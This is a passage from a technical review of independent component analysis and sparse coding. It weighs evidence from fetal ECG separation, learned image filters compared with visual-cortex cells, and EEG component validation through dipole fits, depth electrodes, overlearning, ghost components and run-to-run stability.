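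Other groups report similar accuracy. *Fetal Electrocardiogram Signal Extraction Based on Fast Independent Component Analysis* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tests a method that combines ICA with a matrix decomposition closely related to PCA. The method found 96.90 per cent of the beats in recordings from the PhysioNet database and a second collection. *A Combined Independent Source Separation and Quality Index Optimization Method* (Billeci and Varanini, 2017) reports scores on simulated recordings of 97.61 per cent with ICA alone and 98.78 per cent after adding a measure of signal quality.

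These scores are good evidence that the extracted signals follow the fetal heartbeat, but weaker evidence that independence is what separates it from the mother's. De Lathauwer and colleagues point out that PCA can also separate sources of very different strength, with an error that shrinks as the difference grows. In the recordings that Martinek and colleagues used, the mother's heartbeat averaged about five times the power of the fetal one.

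An extracted heartbeat can have the right timing but a distorted waveform. Doctors look for signs of oxygen shortage in the shape of each beat, and Martinek and colleagues found that both methods flattened parts of it. They considered only five of the twelve recordings good enough for analyzing this shape. In the good examples they show, the ratio between two key wave heights was the same as in the scalp signal.

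### Why these cases were favourable

Engineers knew from acoustics and the electrical properties of the body how the sources mix before they ran any algorithm. They knew that the instantaneous model was wrong for a room and which model to use instead. They also had few sources to find, typically two or three voices or two hearts. Schobben and colleagues warn that algorithms that work well on small problems can fail badly as the number of sources grows.

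The most unusual advantage was a separate recording of a source. Even for the fetal heart, this is possible only in labour, after the membranes have ruptured. For muscles, researchers can obtain a comparable reference by inserting electrodes. Matonia, Jezewski and colleagues (2020), in *Fetal electrocardiograms, direct and abdominal with reference heartbeat annotations*, also published ten recordings from pregnancy, when no signal from the fetal scalp was available. Their software subtracted the mother's average heartbeat from the abdominal signals and marked the fetal beats in what remained, and experts corrected the marks. Checking an ICA component against those marks compares two analyses of signals from the same electrodes, so an error in the signals could affect both.

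## Natural images: learned filters and the visual cortex

Unlike a fetal heartbeat, the individual sources of a photograph can't be recorded directly, and it isn't obvious what they would be. Researchers have instead compared the components of natural images with cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A good match would support the claim that the components describe what V1 does. It would be much weaker evidence that they are causes of the images, because a brain can describe a scene in terms unrelated to the processes that produced it.

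Many V1 cells, known as simple cells, respond roughly as if they added up the light in a small part of the visual field, with positive weights in some places and negative in others. This pattern of weights is the cell's receptive field, which typically consists of a few parallel stripes. Physiologists describe such fields as localised (confined to a small region), oriented (the stripes run in one direction) and bandpass (the cell responds only to stripes within a limited range of widths).

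### Learning a sparse code from photographs

By 1996 several groups had tried and failed to derive a full set of such fields from the statistics of photographs. PCA, for example, returns wave patterns that cover the whole image patch. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) explains why. Any patch is a sum of waves of different widths and directions, and the waves line up at a sharp edge. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and these depend only on the strength of each wave, so PCA cannot detect the alignment. Shifting all the waves at random turns the photographs into noise, but PCA still returns the same components.

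*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, which Olshausen and Field published in the same year, reports what happened when they looked for a sparse description instead. They started with ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Broad areas of light and shade vary much more in brightness than fine detail does, so they would dominate the squared error. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field whitened the photographs with a filter that multiplies each spatial frequency f by

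R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴)

where f₀ is 200 cycles per picture. The filter amplifies a pattern with 100 stripes across the picture about nine times as much as one with 10. Above 141 cycles it falls off steeply, which removes distortions caused by the square pixel grid.

They then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learned a dictionary of 192 atoms. The cost for each patch y was

‖y − Dz‖² + λ[log(1 + (z₁/σ)²) + log(1 + (z₂/σ)²) + …]

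where σ is a scaling constant. The logarithm has much the same effect as the absolute values in the usual sparse-coding penalty. With σ = 1, two atoms that are each active at a strength of 1 cost log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, whereas one atom at a strength of 1.41, which has the same energy, costs only log 3 = 1.10. Two other penalties, including the absolute value, gave similar results.

The atoms began as random patterns. The algorithm adjusted them slightly after every 100 patches and rescaled them over time to keep the variances of their activities equal. They settled after about 400,000 patches.

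Almost all the final atoms were localised, oriented and bandpass, although the objective function has no term for stripes or edges. They covered 1.1 octaves of frequency on average (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells.

Olshausen and Field also checked that the algorithm does not impose this shape on all data. They built artificial images from single pixels, from gratings that filled the patch, and from Gabor functions, which are striped patterns that fade with distance from the centre. In every case only a few elements were strongly active at once, and the algorithm recovered the elements. It can therefore find sparse sources where they exist. The test does not show what the algorithm returns for images that were not generated by sparse sources, and photographs may be such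 images.

### The ICA counterpart

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, drew 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They treated each patch as a mixture x = As with as many components as pixels. After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found, and it has 10,296 unknown angles. Their algorithm searched for the rotation that made the 144 outputs as independent as possible, assuming that each output has a sparse distribution, with a sharp peak and long tails.

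ICA returns two patterns for each component. The atom, a column of the mixing matrix, is what the component adds to the patch. The filter is the set of weights that measures the component's strength. A receptive field is also a set of weights for measuring light, so it should be compared with the filter. Bell and Sejnowski found atoms that looked like short edges and filters that were localised and mostly oriented. They obtained similar filters from several random starting points. The outputs of the ICA filters had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA filters and 4.5 for filters that only whiten the image.

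Most of these filters responded to very fine detail, whereas Olshausen and Field's atoms covered a range of scales. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's whitened images, they also obtained atoms at several scales, so part of the difference came from how each group prepared its photographs.

### Comparisons with recorded cells

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, made the first detailed comparison. They took 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns, and ran ICA many times, typically on 120,000 patches from about 100 consecutive photographs. They then compared the filters with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys.

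Four properties had similar distributions in filters and cells: the range of frequencies to which each responded, the range of orientations, the length, and the ratio of length to width. None of the four differed significantly, but the tests were lenient. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the large variation between sets of photographs as the margin of error for the filters. They also rescaled the filter lengths to fit the cells, so they tested only the shape of that distribution.

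The fifth property, preferred spatial frequency, clearly did not match. Simple cells' preferred scales range from coarse to fine, while almost all the filters clustered near the finest scale that the pixels allow. The use of still images may explain part of this gap, because ICA produced many coarser filters in a preliminary analysis of video.

Far too many of the filters were exactly horizontal or vertical, in part because of an artifact of the ICA objective, which favours filters that line up with the rows and columns of pixels. Horizons and tree trunks could also have caused the excess, so van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred direction from the scenes. The excess shrank somewhat but did not disappear. In early runs, about 30 per cent of the filters were also unoriented patterns a few pixels across. They attributed these to the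 pixel grid as well and left them out of the comparison. When they later reduced each patch from 324 dimensions to 240 before running ICA, the unoriented filters no longer appeared.

A stricter test came from Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*. He mapped the fields of macaque V1 cells in two dimensions and kept 70 for which he could rule out eye movements. He fitted a Gabor function to each field and expressed its size as a number of stripe cycles:

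n_x = σ_x f and n_y = σ_y f

Here f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, and σ_x and σ_y measure how far the field extends across and along the stripes. Suppose the stripes repeat once per degree of visual angle. If σ_x is 0.5 degrees, n_x is 0.5 and two or three stripes are clearly visible. If σ_x is 0.1 degrees, the field fades out before a second stripe begins and looks like a blob.

Ringach plotted n_x against n_y for the cells, for van Hateren and van der Schaaf's ICA filters, and for fields from a later version of Olshausen's sparse-coding model. The ICA filters were nearly all alike apart from position, orientation and size. They had more stripes than the cells, as did most of the sparse-coding fields. Neither method produced many of the blob-shaped fields that are common in monkey V1.

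The earlier comparison of length-to-width ratios could not have revealed the surplus of stripes. The published recordings gave only the width of the central stripe, so van Hateren and van der Schaaf assumed that a whole field is about three times as wide as that stripe, which fixes the number of stripes. Ringach himself thought it premature to reject the theories, because the predicted shapes also depend on the choice of photographs, their preprocessing and the algorithm, and nobody had explored those effects thoroughly.

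### Changing the penalty and the size of the dictionary

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected the penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows with the strength of each activity, so it allows many units to be weakly active. Rehn and Sommer replaced it with a fixed charge θ for every active unit, however strong its activity:

½‖y − Dz‖² + θ × (number of active units)

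If the atoms have length 1, a unit with activity a lowers the error term by at most a²/2. This reduction can outweigh the penalty θ for activating the unit only if |a| exceeds √(2θ). Rehn and Sommer set θ to 0.31 for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the threshold is about 0.79, and activities much weaker than that disappear.

Rehn and Sommer trained both models on whitened photographs, with three times as many units as the data had dimensions. The old penalty produced mainly edge detectors, while the new one produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, with a spread of shapes close to that in Ringach's recordings. They attribute the difference to the new penalty being a fixed amount for each active unit, which leaves far fewer units active for any one patch, so each unit learns from a small and specialised selection of patches.

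Part of this agreement comes from tuning. Rehn and Sommer tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one that best matched the recorded cells. But they tuned the older model the same way, and it still failed to produce the full range. They say it lacked fields with many stripes, whereas Ringach found too many stripes in the version he tested, so the implementation matters too.

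Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, asked whether real neurons could learn such a code. In the earlier models, the rule for changing a connection requires information about the fields of many distant units, which a synapse is unlikely to have. Their network uses only information available at each connection, and its units communicate by brief spikes. It learns to keep every unit rarely active and all units uncorrelated. With 1,536 units for patches of 256 pixels, it also learned blobs, striped fields and long edge detectors. Its fields covered the full range of shapes in the macaque data. This does not show that the network produces each shape as often as V1 does, and only 116 of the 250 recorded fields gave a usable Gabor fit.

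The number of atoms also affects their shape. V1 has far more cells than incoming fibres. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate of roughly 100,000 neurons for a 14-by-14 array of fibres, or about 500 per fibre, whereas Olshausen and Field used only 192 atoms for 256 pixels. Zylberberg and colleagues report that the ordinary absolute-value penalty can also produce the full variety of shapes with four times as many units as pixels, although nobody had compared those shapes with recordings quantitatively. Blobs therefore don't require a fixed penalty for each active unit. The match with V1 depends on the penalty and the number of atoms, and the photographs don't determine either.

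In principle, a larger dictionary can also be more accurate. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, generated two-dimensional data from three or four known directions, and their algorithm recovered the directions every time. Complete ICA can return only two components for such data. For photographs, the true directions are unknown, so a new shape in a larger dictionary may describe the images better or may result from the extra atoms.

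### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

Sparse activities alone are not evidence that the atoms are right, because the penalty can make activities sparse even when the atoms are random. Olshausen and Field measured a kurtosis of 7 for activities computed with their random starting atoms, and 20 after learning. In Rehn and Sommer's version of the same model, applying the learned filters directly to the images gave outputs with a kurtosis of 6.6. After the units had competed to lower the penalty, their activities had a kurtosis of 197.

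Filter outputs on photographs also look sparse without any sparsity penalty. Baddeley (1996), in *Searching for filters with "interesting" output distributions*, argued that this happens because contrast varies across images. Suppose that four-fifths of all patches show low-contrast scenes such as sky, one-fifth show foliage with three times the contrast, and every filter's output is Gaussian within each group. The pooled output is then usually small and occasionally large, with an excess kurtosis of about 4.5 whatever the filter's shape. Contrast scales all the outputs together, as the single volume knob did with the two voices, so the resulting sparsity doesn't help ICA choose between directions.

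Bell and Sejnowski's figures only partly fit this argument. Their PCA and whitening filters scored 3.74 and 4.5 although neither method optimizes for sparsity, and variation in contrast could account for both values. But contrast alone would have given the ICA filters a similar score, and they scored 10.04. Photographs must therefore contain some further structure that raises the ICA filters' score, and edges are the obvious candidate.

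That structure matters less for independence than one would expect from the kurtosis. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, and Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, found that ICA removes little more dependence from natural images than PCA and other methods that remove only correlations. This is a serious problem for the theory that simple cells have oriented fields because such fields make their responses independent, since filters without that shape do almost as well. Much dependence also remains after ICA, because no weighted sum of pixels can undo a change in contrast that scales every output at once.

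Performance on practical tasks does not single out the learned atoms either. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, obtained good image recognition with random or barely trained dictionaries, so success at recognition is little evidence that a dictionary contains the sources of images. Researchers now run a related check on sparse autoencoders by training them on untrained networks.

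### Whether the filters are causes of images

Bell and Sejnowski call the components "causes" of the image, and their model adds the causes together. But light does not add when one object hides another. Suppose a leaf sends 4 units of light to a pixel and the sky behind it would have sent 10. The pixel records 4, whereas an additive model gives 14. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf took the logarithm of brightness before running ICA. This turns the product of illumination and surface reflectance into a sum, but it does not make occlusion additive.

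Occlusion produces edges, which is probably why edge-like atoms are useful. But the same atom can be active for the outline of a leaf, the side of a tree trunk or the border of a shadow. It describes a shape that many different processes leave in images, so it doesn't correspond to any single process. A long outline also activates several atoms in a row, and these are not independent because one object produced them all.

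The individual components also depend on the choice of photographs. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf obtained rather different sets of components from two broadly similar collections of photographs, one of a waterside landscape with grass and reeds and the other of the inside of a wood. They concluded that a large collection of images needs more components than a single patch has dimensions. The differences could also mean that each set of components summarizes its own photographs. The same general type of filter appears across image collections and laboratories, but the particular filters vary, and a list of the causes of images would have to specify particular filters.

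### Whether V1 uses a sparse code

The claim about V1 can hold even if none of the components is a cause of images, so occlusion does not count against it. Its difficulty is that many objectives lead to similar filters. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, ICA and several models of how synapses change are all forms of one learning rule, in which a connection changes according to its input and a nonlinear function of the unit's output. With a broad class of such functions, the rule produces oriented fields from natural images. This suggests that the filters reflect something in the photographs rather than a quirk of one algorithm, but it also makes oriented fields in V1 weak evidence for any particular objective. Rehn and Sommer acknowledge that models designed to recognise a pattern despite changes in position or size, or to respond slowly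 to changing scenes, also produce fields like those of simple cells.

Baddeley objected to sparse coding on the grounds that maximising kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski concede that their own filters partly confirm this. They doubt that it counts against the theory, because narrow filters can locate a sharp edge precisely and because their random image patches poorly imitate how moving eyes sample a scene.

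The small gain in independence matters less if keeping few cells active benefits the brain in other ways. Rehn and Sommer estimated one such benefit by converting the activities in their models into spikes and counting how many an ideal observer would need to tell which patch the network was encoding. The observer needed almost ten times fewer spikes with a fixed penalty for each active unit than with Olshausen and Field's penalty. Spikes use energy, so a brain could benefit from such a code even if its cells' responses remained dependent.

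Recordings of many cells during natural viewing test the theory more directly than the shapes of the cells' receptive fields. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* predicts that V1 cells should interact, because in an overcomplete code only the atoms needed for a given image should be active. Experiments that Zylberberg and colleagues reviewed in 2011 fit this prediction. When a natural image covers more of the visual field, inhibitory connections between V1 cells make their responses sparser and less correlated. The review describes the wider evidence as mixed, since studies have reported sparse activity in the cortex, dense activity, and both together. It also notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse the activity would have to be.

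## EEG: components checked against eyes, muscles and brain tissue

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Researchers can record some of the sources of these voltages separately, which they cannot do for a photograph. Electrodes near the eyes pick up eye movements, and electrodes that doctors place inside the brains of some patients with epilepsy to plan surgery record brain activity.

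ICA's instantaneous mixing model also suits EEG because, as with the fetal heartbeat, the signals reach every electrode almost instantly and add together there. Each source has a scalp map, a column of the mixing matrix that shows how strongly the source reaches each electrode.

Independence is a less certain assumption. Delorme, Palmer and colleagues defend it on anatomical grounds in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (2012). Nerve cells in the cortex have far more connections within a tenth of a millimetre than over longer distances, so cells in one small patch often act together while distant patches act largely separately. Scalp electrodes detect mainly this coordinated activity, because the voltages of uncoordinated cells cancel out. But brain areas influence one another, and some activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, travels across the cortex and so has no fixed scalp map.

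### Recognising eyes, hearts and muscles

Analysts usually identify a component from its scalp map, frequency spectrum and time course. A blink's map is strongest near the eyes, a heartbeat has a regular rhythm, and a loose electrode produces a map with a single peak at that electrode. ICA generally separates blinks and heartbeats well, because each reaches the scalp in a nearly constant pattern.

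Muscle components are harder to check than eye components. In *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG*, Hipp and Siegel (2013) recorded from 126 scalp electrodes on each of 24 people watching two moving bars. They classed a component as muscle if its map covered a very small area, its power was high across frequencies above 30 hertz, and its strength varied greatly during the session. On average, 46 components per person met these criteria. Removing them reduced the power between 50 and 100 hertz by 62 per cent at electrodes over the visual cortex, where Hipp and Siegel were looking for a response to the bars.

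The cleaned signal showed two bursts of high-frequency activity, about 0.3 and 1.1 seconds after the bars appeared. Recordings from electrodes below the eyes suggested that the bursts came from microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that people make about once a second. Microsaccades became rare after the bars appeared, then rebounded at about the time of each burst. The eye muscles produce a brief electrical spike at the start of each movement, and this spike also reaches electrodes at the back of the head. Without the electrodes below the eyes, researchers could easily have mistaken the bursts for brain activity.

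Classifying components by eye takes time and expertise, so many laboratories use programs such as ICLabel, which are trained on components that people have already labelled. *Removal of muscular artifacts in EEG signals* (Frølich and Dowding, 2018) used a similar program, IC_MARC, which gives each component a probability of belonging to one of six classes: blinks, sideways eye movements, heartbeats, muscle, brain activity and mixtures. Trained on one study and tested on another, it recognised brain components with a balanced accuracy of 88 per cent over 8,023 components. That figure measures agreement with human labels, and the program will reproduce any mistake the experts share about what brain activity looks like.

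A component may also have no single correct label. In *ICA-S³M*, Tou, He and colleagues (2026) describe how sustained muscle tension spreads over many components, each of which also contains brain activity. One reason they give is that a tense muscle contains many fibres that fire at different times, so there can be more sources than electrodes. The other is that the pattern on the scalp changes as a person tenses different muscles, while ICA assumes a fixed mixing matrix. ICLabel can't separate the two kinds of activity, so discarding such a component loses brain activity and keeping it retains muscle activity. Tou and colleagues separate them within each component by modelling brain activity as rhythms and muscle activity as broadband noise. In their tests, this worked better than rejecting whole components with ICLabel.

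### The dipole test

Eye and muscle components have recognisable causes outside the brain. For brain components, Delorme and colleagues looked for a physical property that a genuine source should have. A small patch of active cortex produces nearly the same voltages on the scalp as a single electrical dipole, a point-like current with a position and a direction. Unlike the heart's dipole, the patch's dipole doesn't rotate, so one component should be enough to represent it.

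To test a component, the analyst finds the dipole whose predicted scalp map d comes closest to the component's map m. The residual variance is the share of the map that the dipole leaves unexplained:

residual variance = Σ(mᵢ − dᵢ)² / Σmᵢ²

The sums run over the electrodes. A residual variance of 10 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 between the two maps. Delorme and colleagues called components with a residual variance below 10 per cent near-dipolar.

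They ran 22 algorithms on recordings from 13 people who were memorising letters. Each recording had 71 channels and about 300,000 time points. Besides testing the scalp maps, they measured how independent each algorithm had made the time courses. The measure was mutual information, which is zero for independent signals and grows with any kind of dependence between them. Estimating the total mutual information among 71 signals is impractical, but the amount an algorithm removes is much easier to compute. If W is the unmixing matrix and y = Wx are the components, the reduction is

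Σh(xᵢ) − Σh(yᵢ) + log|det W|

where h is the entropy, or unpredictability, of a single signal. The entropy of all the signals taken together cancels out of the calculation.

| Method | Mutual information removed (kilobits per second) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
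| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

AMICA, an ICA algorithm that fits the shape of each component's distribution, produced components that were more independent than any other algorithm's. About 34 of its 71 components were near-dipolar, compared with about 3 for PCA, most of which were dominated by eye movements. Across 18 of the algorithms, those that removed more mutual information also produced more near-dipolar components. With a stricter threshold of 5 per cent residual variance, this relationship was almost linear (R² = 0.96).

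This result is striking because none of the algorithms receives information about where the electrodes are. Shuffling the channels would leave the components' time courses unchanged, so an ICA algorithm has no direct way to favour maps that look like dipoles. Delorme and colleagues consider the result compatible with many components coming from single patches of cortex. However, the near-dipolar components also include ones from muscles, eye movements and noisy electrodes, so 34 is not a count of brain sources.

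The straight line also depends on which algorithms you include. Delorme and colleagues left out sphering and three others, explaining that those three had removed less mutual information than sphering. But six of the 18 methods they kept, including PCA, had also removed less than sphering. One of the excluded algorithms, ERICA, removed the least mutual information but still returned a larger share of near-dipolar components than FastICA. Within individual recordings the relationship was weaker, with an average R² of 0.64, and in one of the 13 it was not positive.

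The share of near-dipolar components might be different in an ordinary group of volunteers, because Delorme and colleagues chose their participants after inspecting earlier ICA results. From 23 people, they selected seven with many dipole-like maps and seven with fewer, and later dropped one whose recording no algorithm could separate well.

### Why sphering scored 87 per cent

Sphering had by far the highest share of near-dipolar components, even though it is a form of whitening and so only removes correlations. It uses whichever rotation of the whitened signals keeps each one as close as possible to one of the original channels. Whatever the sources are, the map of each component therefore peaks at one electrode and fades around it, like the map of a dipole just below that electrode, pointing straight outwards.

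These maps would be plausible for a brain with a smooth surface, but most of the human cortex lies in folds, where many patches point sideways. Sphering also could not reproduce the sideways-pointing maps of lateral eye movements or of a forehead muscle, and its time courses correlated poorly with those of the matching ICA components.

Many ICA algorithms, including AMICA and Infomax, begin with sphered data, so their initial maps are mostly dipole-like. They lose some of these dipole-like maps as they make the components more independent. Across algorithms, however, those that reach greater independence tend to produce more dipole-like maps. PCA is at a disadvantage because it keeps its maps at right angles, which turns the later ones into checkerboards that no single dipole could produce.

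A plausibility score is therefore evidence for a source only if the method does not produce the plausible feature automatically. A genuine source can also score poorly. Both eyes blink together, so two dipoles fit a blink component better than one. Strongly connected patches in both halves of the brain can likewise act as one source.

A decomposition with a high score may still be unsuitable for a particular purpose. Frølich and Dowding tested this on 18 people who pressed a brake pedal about once a second and tended to move their heads at the same time. Brain rhythms between 15 and 30 hertz weaken around a foot movement, while muscle activity adds power in this range. Low power during the movement therefore indicates that an algorithm has removed the muscle activity and kept the brain's response.

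They ran ICA on the ordinary recordings and on copies with frequencies below 14 hertz removed, then applied both sets of unmixing weights to the ordinary recordings. On their contamination score, where lower is better, the uncleaned data scored 5.70. Extended Infomax reduced this to −0.28 when trained on the ordinary recordings and to −5.46 when trained on the filtered ones. But filtering lowered its dipole score from 7.00 to 6.44, and significantly lowered the dipole scores of the three ICA methods overall. Choosing the decomposition with the more dipole-like maps would therefore have left more muscle activity in the data.

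### Checks against electrodes inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes insert thin electrodes into a patient's brain to find where seizures begin, so that they can remove that part. If the patient wears scalp electrodes at the same time, researchers can compare a component of the scalp recording with a signal recorded from brain tissue.

Barborica, Mindruta and colleagues (2021) did this with 14 patients in Bucharest in *Extracting seizure onset from surface EEG with independent component analysis*. They analysed eight of the patients, leaving out four who had no seizure during the joint recording, one whose seizure was obscured on the scalp by muscle activity, and one whose seizures did not start in a single area. For each of the eight, they ran ICA on 30 seconds of scalp EEG around the start of a seizure. They kept components for which a dipole explained more than 90 per cent of the map, and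 an epilepsy specialist chose the one that best captured the seizure. They then measured its coherence with every depth signal, meaning how consistently the two varied together at each frequency.

In the two patients whose seizures began near the surface of the brain, the component matched the depth signal well. One of these seizures started with fast, weak activity at around 60 hertz that was barely visible on the scalp, but ICA isolated it. The component's dipole lay 4.4 millimetres from the nearest depth contact in the area where the seizure began. In the other patient, the component matched the correct depth signal most closely, although its dipole was 38.6 millimetres from where that signal was recorded. In both patients, the component was more coherent with the seizure area than the best scalp electrode was.

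The other six seizures began deeper, in places such as the insula and the amygdala, and the components matched them poorly. Across all eight patients, the average distance between the dipole and the centre of the seizure area was 47.2 millimetres. Two other ways of locating the components did no better. In preliminary tests with small electrical pulses at known positions, the average error was 18.9 millimetres, so the location method probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy.

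All eight components had passed the dipole test, so a good fit did not show that a component came from where the dipole indicated or that it represented the start of the seizure. One reason, according to Barborica and colleagues, is that a large active area of cortex can resemble a single dipole located too deep in the brain. The depth electrodes are also limited, because they sample only the places where doctors expected to find the seizures, and the true starting point may lie between them.

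A similar study had more success with deep sources. In *Deep brain activities can be detected with magnetoencephalography*, Pizzo, Roehri and colleagues (2019) used 248 sensors to record the brain's magnetic field in 14 patients who also had depth electrodes. They studied the brief spikes of abnormal activity that occur between seizures, especially those from the hippocampus and amygdala, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. To count as a match, a component had to track the depth signal without delay, and the strength of the two had to vary together from spike to spike. Requiring no delay helps exclude activity that began in the deep structure and reached the component's source later.

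When Pizzo and colleagues used the depth recordings to choose the moments for ICA to analyse, they found components matching the inner temporal lobe in eight patients. When they ran ICA on the continuous magnetic recording instead, they found components that matched this region alone in six patients. Of the 115 components that matched some depth signal, only 5 stood out from the rest of the magnetic recording at the time of the spikes, so few of these signals could have been found by looking at the sensors.

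Location was again less certain than timing. With help from the depth recordings, a dipole fitted 9 of 11 inner temporal components well and placed 8 of them in the correct region. Without that help, it fitted 14 of 20 well and placed only 9 of them in the correct region. Some other components matched several structures, such as the hippocampus and the thalamus. Such a component may describe a network that acts in unison. If so, it has real causes in the brain but does not correspond to one patch of tissue.

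The two studies don't contradict each other. Pizzo and colleagues had many more sensors and 16 to 185 spikes per patient. Barborica and colleagues had 20 to 37 scalp electrodes and analysed seizure onset, which is often fast and confined to a small area. Both studies involved epileptic activity, which is unusually synchronised, so neither shows how well ICA recovers the ordinary activity of a healthy brain.

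### False components from too little data

Some components have no source. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warned that ICA can return spike-like signals when a recording has too few samples or too much noise, a problem they called overlearning.

As an extreme example, suppose a recording has 100 channels and 100 time points. Even if it is pure noise, some rotation of the whitened data makes each component equal to 10 at one time point and 0 at all the others. Each component then has a variance of about 1 and an excess kurtosis of about 97, compared with 3 for a Laplacian source. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis will therefore select these spikes over almost any real source. The spikes are artifacts of the objective and disappear only when there are many more time points than channels.

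Brain recordings change slowly, so neighbouring time points have similar values and it is hard to form a component with a spike one sample wide. Särelä and Vigário found that false components in such data look like smooth bumps, which are easier than spikes to mistake for brain activity.

In *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, Sebek, Bortel and Sovka (2018) ran ICA on two seconds of EEG containing muscle activity. ICA separated the muscle activity from the brain signals when they used 9 electrodes, but with 111 it returned components made of occasional bumps that resembled neither. With the extra electrodes, ICA had to estimate 6,105 rotation angles instead of 36 from a recording of the same length.

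A rule of thumb among EEG researchers is that a recording should have more than 20 times as many samples as the square of the number of electrodes, at sampling rates up to 256 hertz. For 71 electrodes this means about 100,000 samples, and Delorme and colleagues had three times as many. The seizure recordings in Bucharest used 32 electrodes and lasted 30 seconds, but the rule requires 80 seconds at 256 hertz. Barborica and colleagues sampled much faster, but they removed all frequencies above 100 hertz, so the extra samples added little information.

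Sebek and colleagues note that a longer recording can violate ICA's assumption of a fixed mixing matrix, because the scalp map of a muscle may stay constant for only a few seconds. Using PCA to reduce the number of channels can discard weak brain signals. Sebek and colleagues propose running ICA separately on small groups of neighbouring electrodes and combining the cleaned signals. Rerunning ICA on resampled data can reveal components that depend on a few time points.

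### Ghost components

Even a long recording can produce a false component if some channels contain no new information. Suppose an analyst records from three electrodes and subtracts their average from each, a common step called average referencing. The three new signals always add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other two. The rank of the data, which is the smallest number of channels from which the rest can be calculated, is therefore 2. If the analyst then uses ICA to extract three components, there are only two signals' worth of data to make them from.

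In *ICA's bug*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined "ghosts", the extra components that ICA can return when one channel is almost a combination of the others. They first mixed four recorded voices and made two of the mixtures more and more alike. ICA recovered the voices until the variance in the direction of least variation fell below about 10⁻⁷. They then took a 30-channel EEG recording and replaced one channel with an estimate calculated from the others, as analysts often do when an electrode is faulty. The estimate left a tiny variance in a direction that should have had none, and ICA returned a ghost.

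The ghost's time course looked like white noise. Its spectrum was flat, without the 60-hertz power-supply hum present in the other components, and it showed no response to visual stimuli. But its scalp map looked normal and overlapped heavily with that of the strongest component, as if the algorithm had partly duplicated that component. A single dipole left only about 3.5 per cent of the map unexplained, compared with an average of 20 per cent for the components. An analyst who relied on the dipole test would have ranked the ghost among the best brain components in the recording.

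Kim and colleagues described this as a bug in ICA. They also blamed the widespread mistake of leaving out the original reference electrode in average referencing. Delorme and Makeig (2023), in *This is no "ICA bug"*, replied that Infomax was never designed for rank-deficient data, and that even correct re-referencing can reduce the rank. Both sides are partly right about re-referencing. With three recorded channels, if the analyst adds the reference as a fourth channel that reads zero and subtracts the average of all four, the four signals still add up to zero. Dropping one leaves three channels with a rank of 3, which is safe for ICA.

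Delorme and Makeig traced the failure to the rank estimate that EEGLAB, a widely used analysis program they developed, makes before running ICA. They tested 39 recordings with 64 channels and a true rank of 63. In standard double precision, one method returned 64 for every recording because rounding errors turned an exact zero into a small positive number. A second method, which ignored variances below 10⁻⁷, returned 63 every time. EEGLAB had been using the larger of the two estimates. Kim and colleagues had proposed using the smaller, and Delorme and Makeig adopted that change.

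## Repeated runs and resampled data: what stability shows

When ICA builds a false component from a few time points of a short recording, the component usually disappears if the analyst leaves out some of those points and reruns the algorithm. Brain-imaging researchers have built formal stability tests on this idea. The conclusions such a test can support depend on which causes of variation it includes.

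### Why components change from run to run

Two runs on the same data can stop at different local optima because they start from different random weights. Himberg and Hyvärinen warn that some of these optima are far worse than the best solution. Rerunning the algorithm from new starting weights exposes the problem, and researchers run a similar check when they retrain a sparse autoencoder with a different seed.

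The limited length of the recording is another cause. Even if the ICA model is exactly right and the algorithm always finds the best solution, two minutes of data give only an estimate of a statistic such as kurtosis. The estimate peaks slightly away from the true axis, and another two minutes of data would put the peak somewhere else. Rerunning ICA from new starting weights cannot reveal this error, because every run uses the same data. The bootstrap can reveal it by running ICA on many artificial recordings and comparing the results. Each artificial recording has the original length and is made by drawing time points at random from the real one, so that some points appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear at all.

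Himberg and Hyvärinen note that real data never follow the ICA model exactly, so the objective may have several equally good optima. If it does, the components are not well defined, and neither a better optimiser nor a longer recording would show which set to prefer.

### How Icasso scores a component

Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote a program called Icasso to measure the first two kinds of variation. They and a colleague later presented the method to brain-imaging researchers in *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization* (2004).

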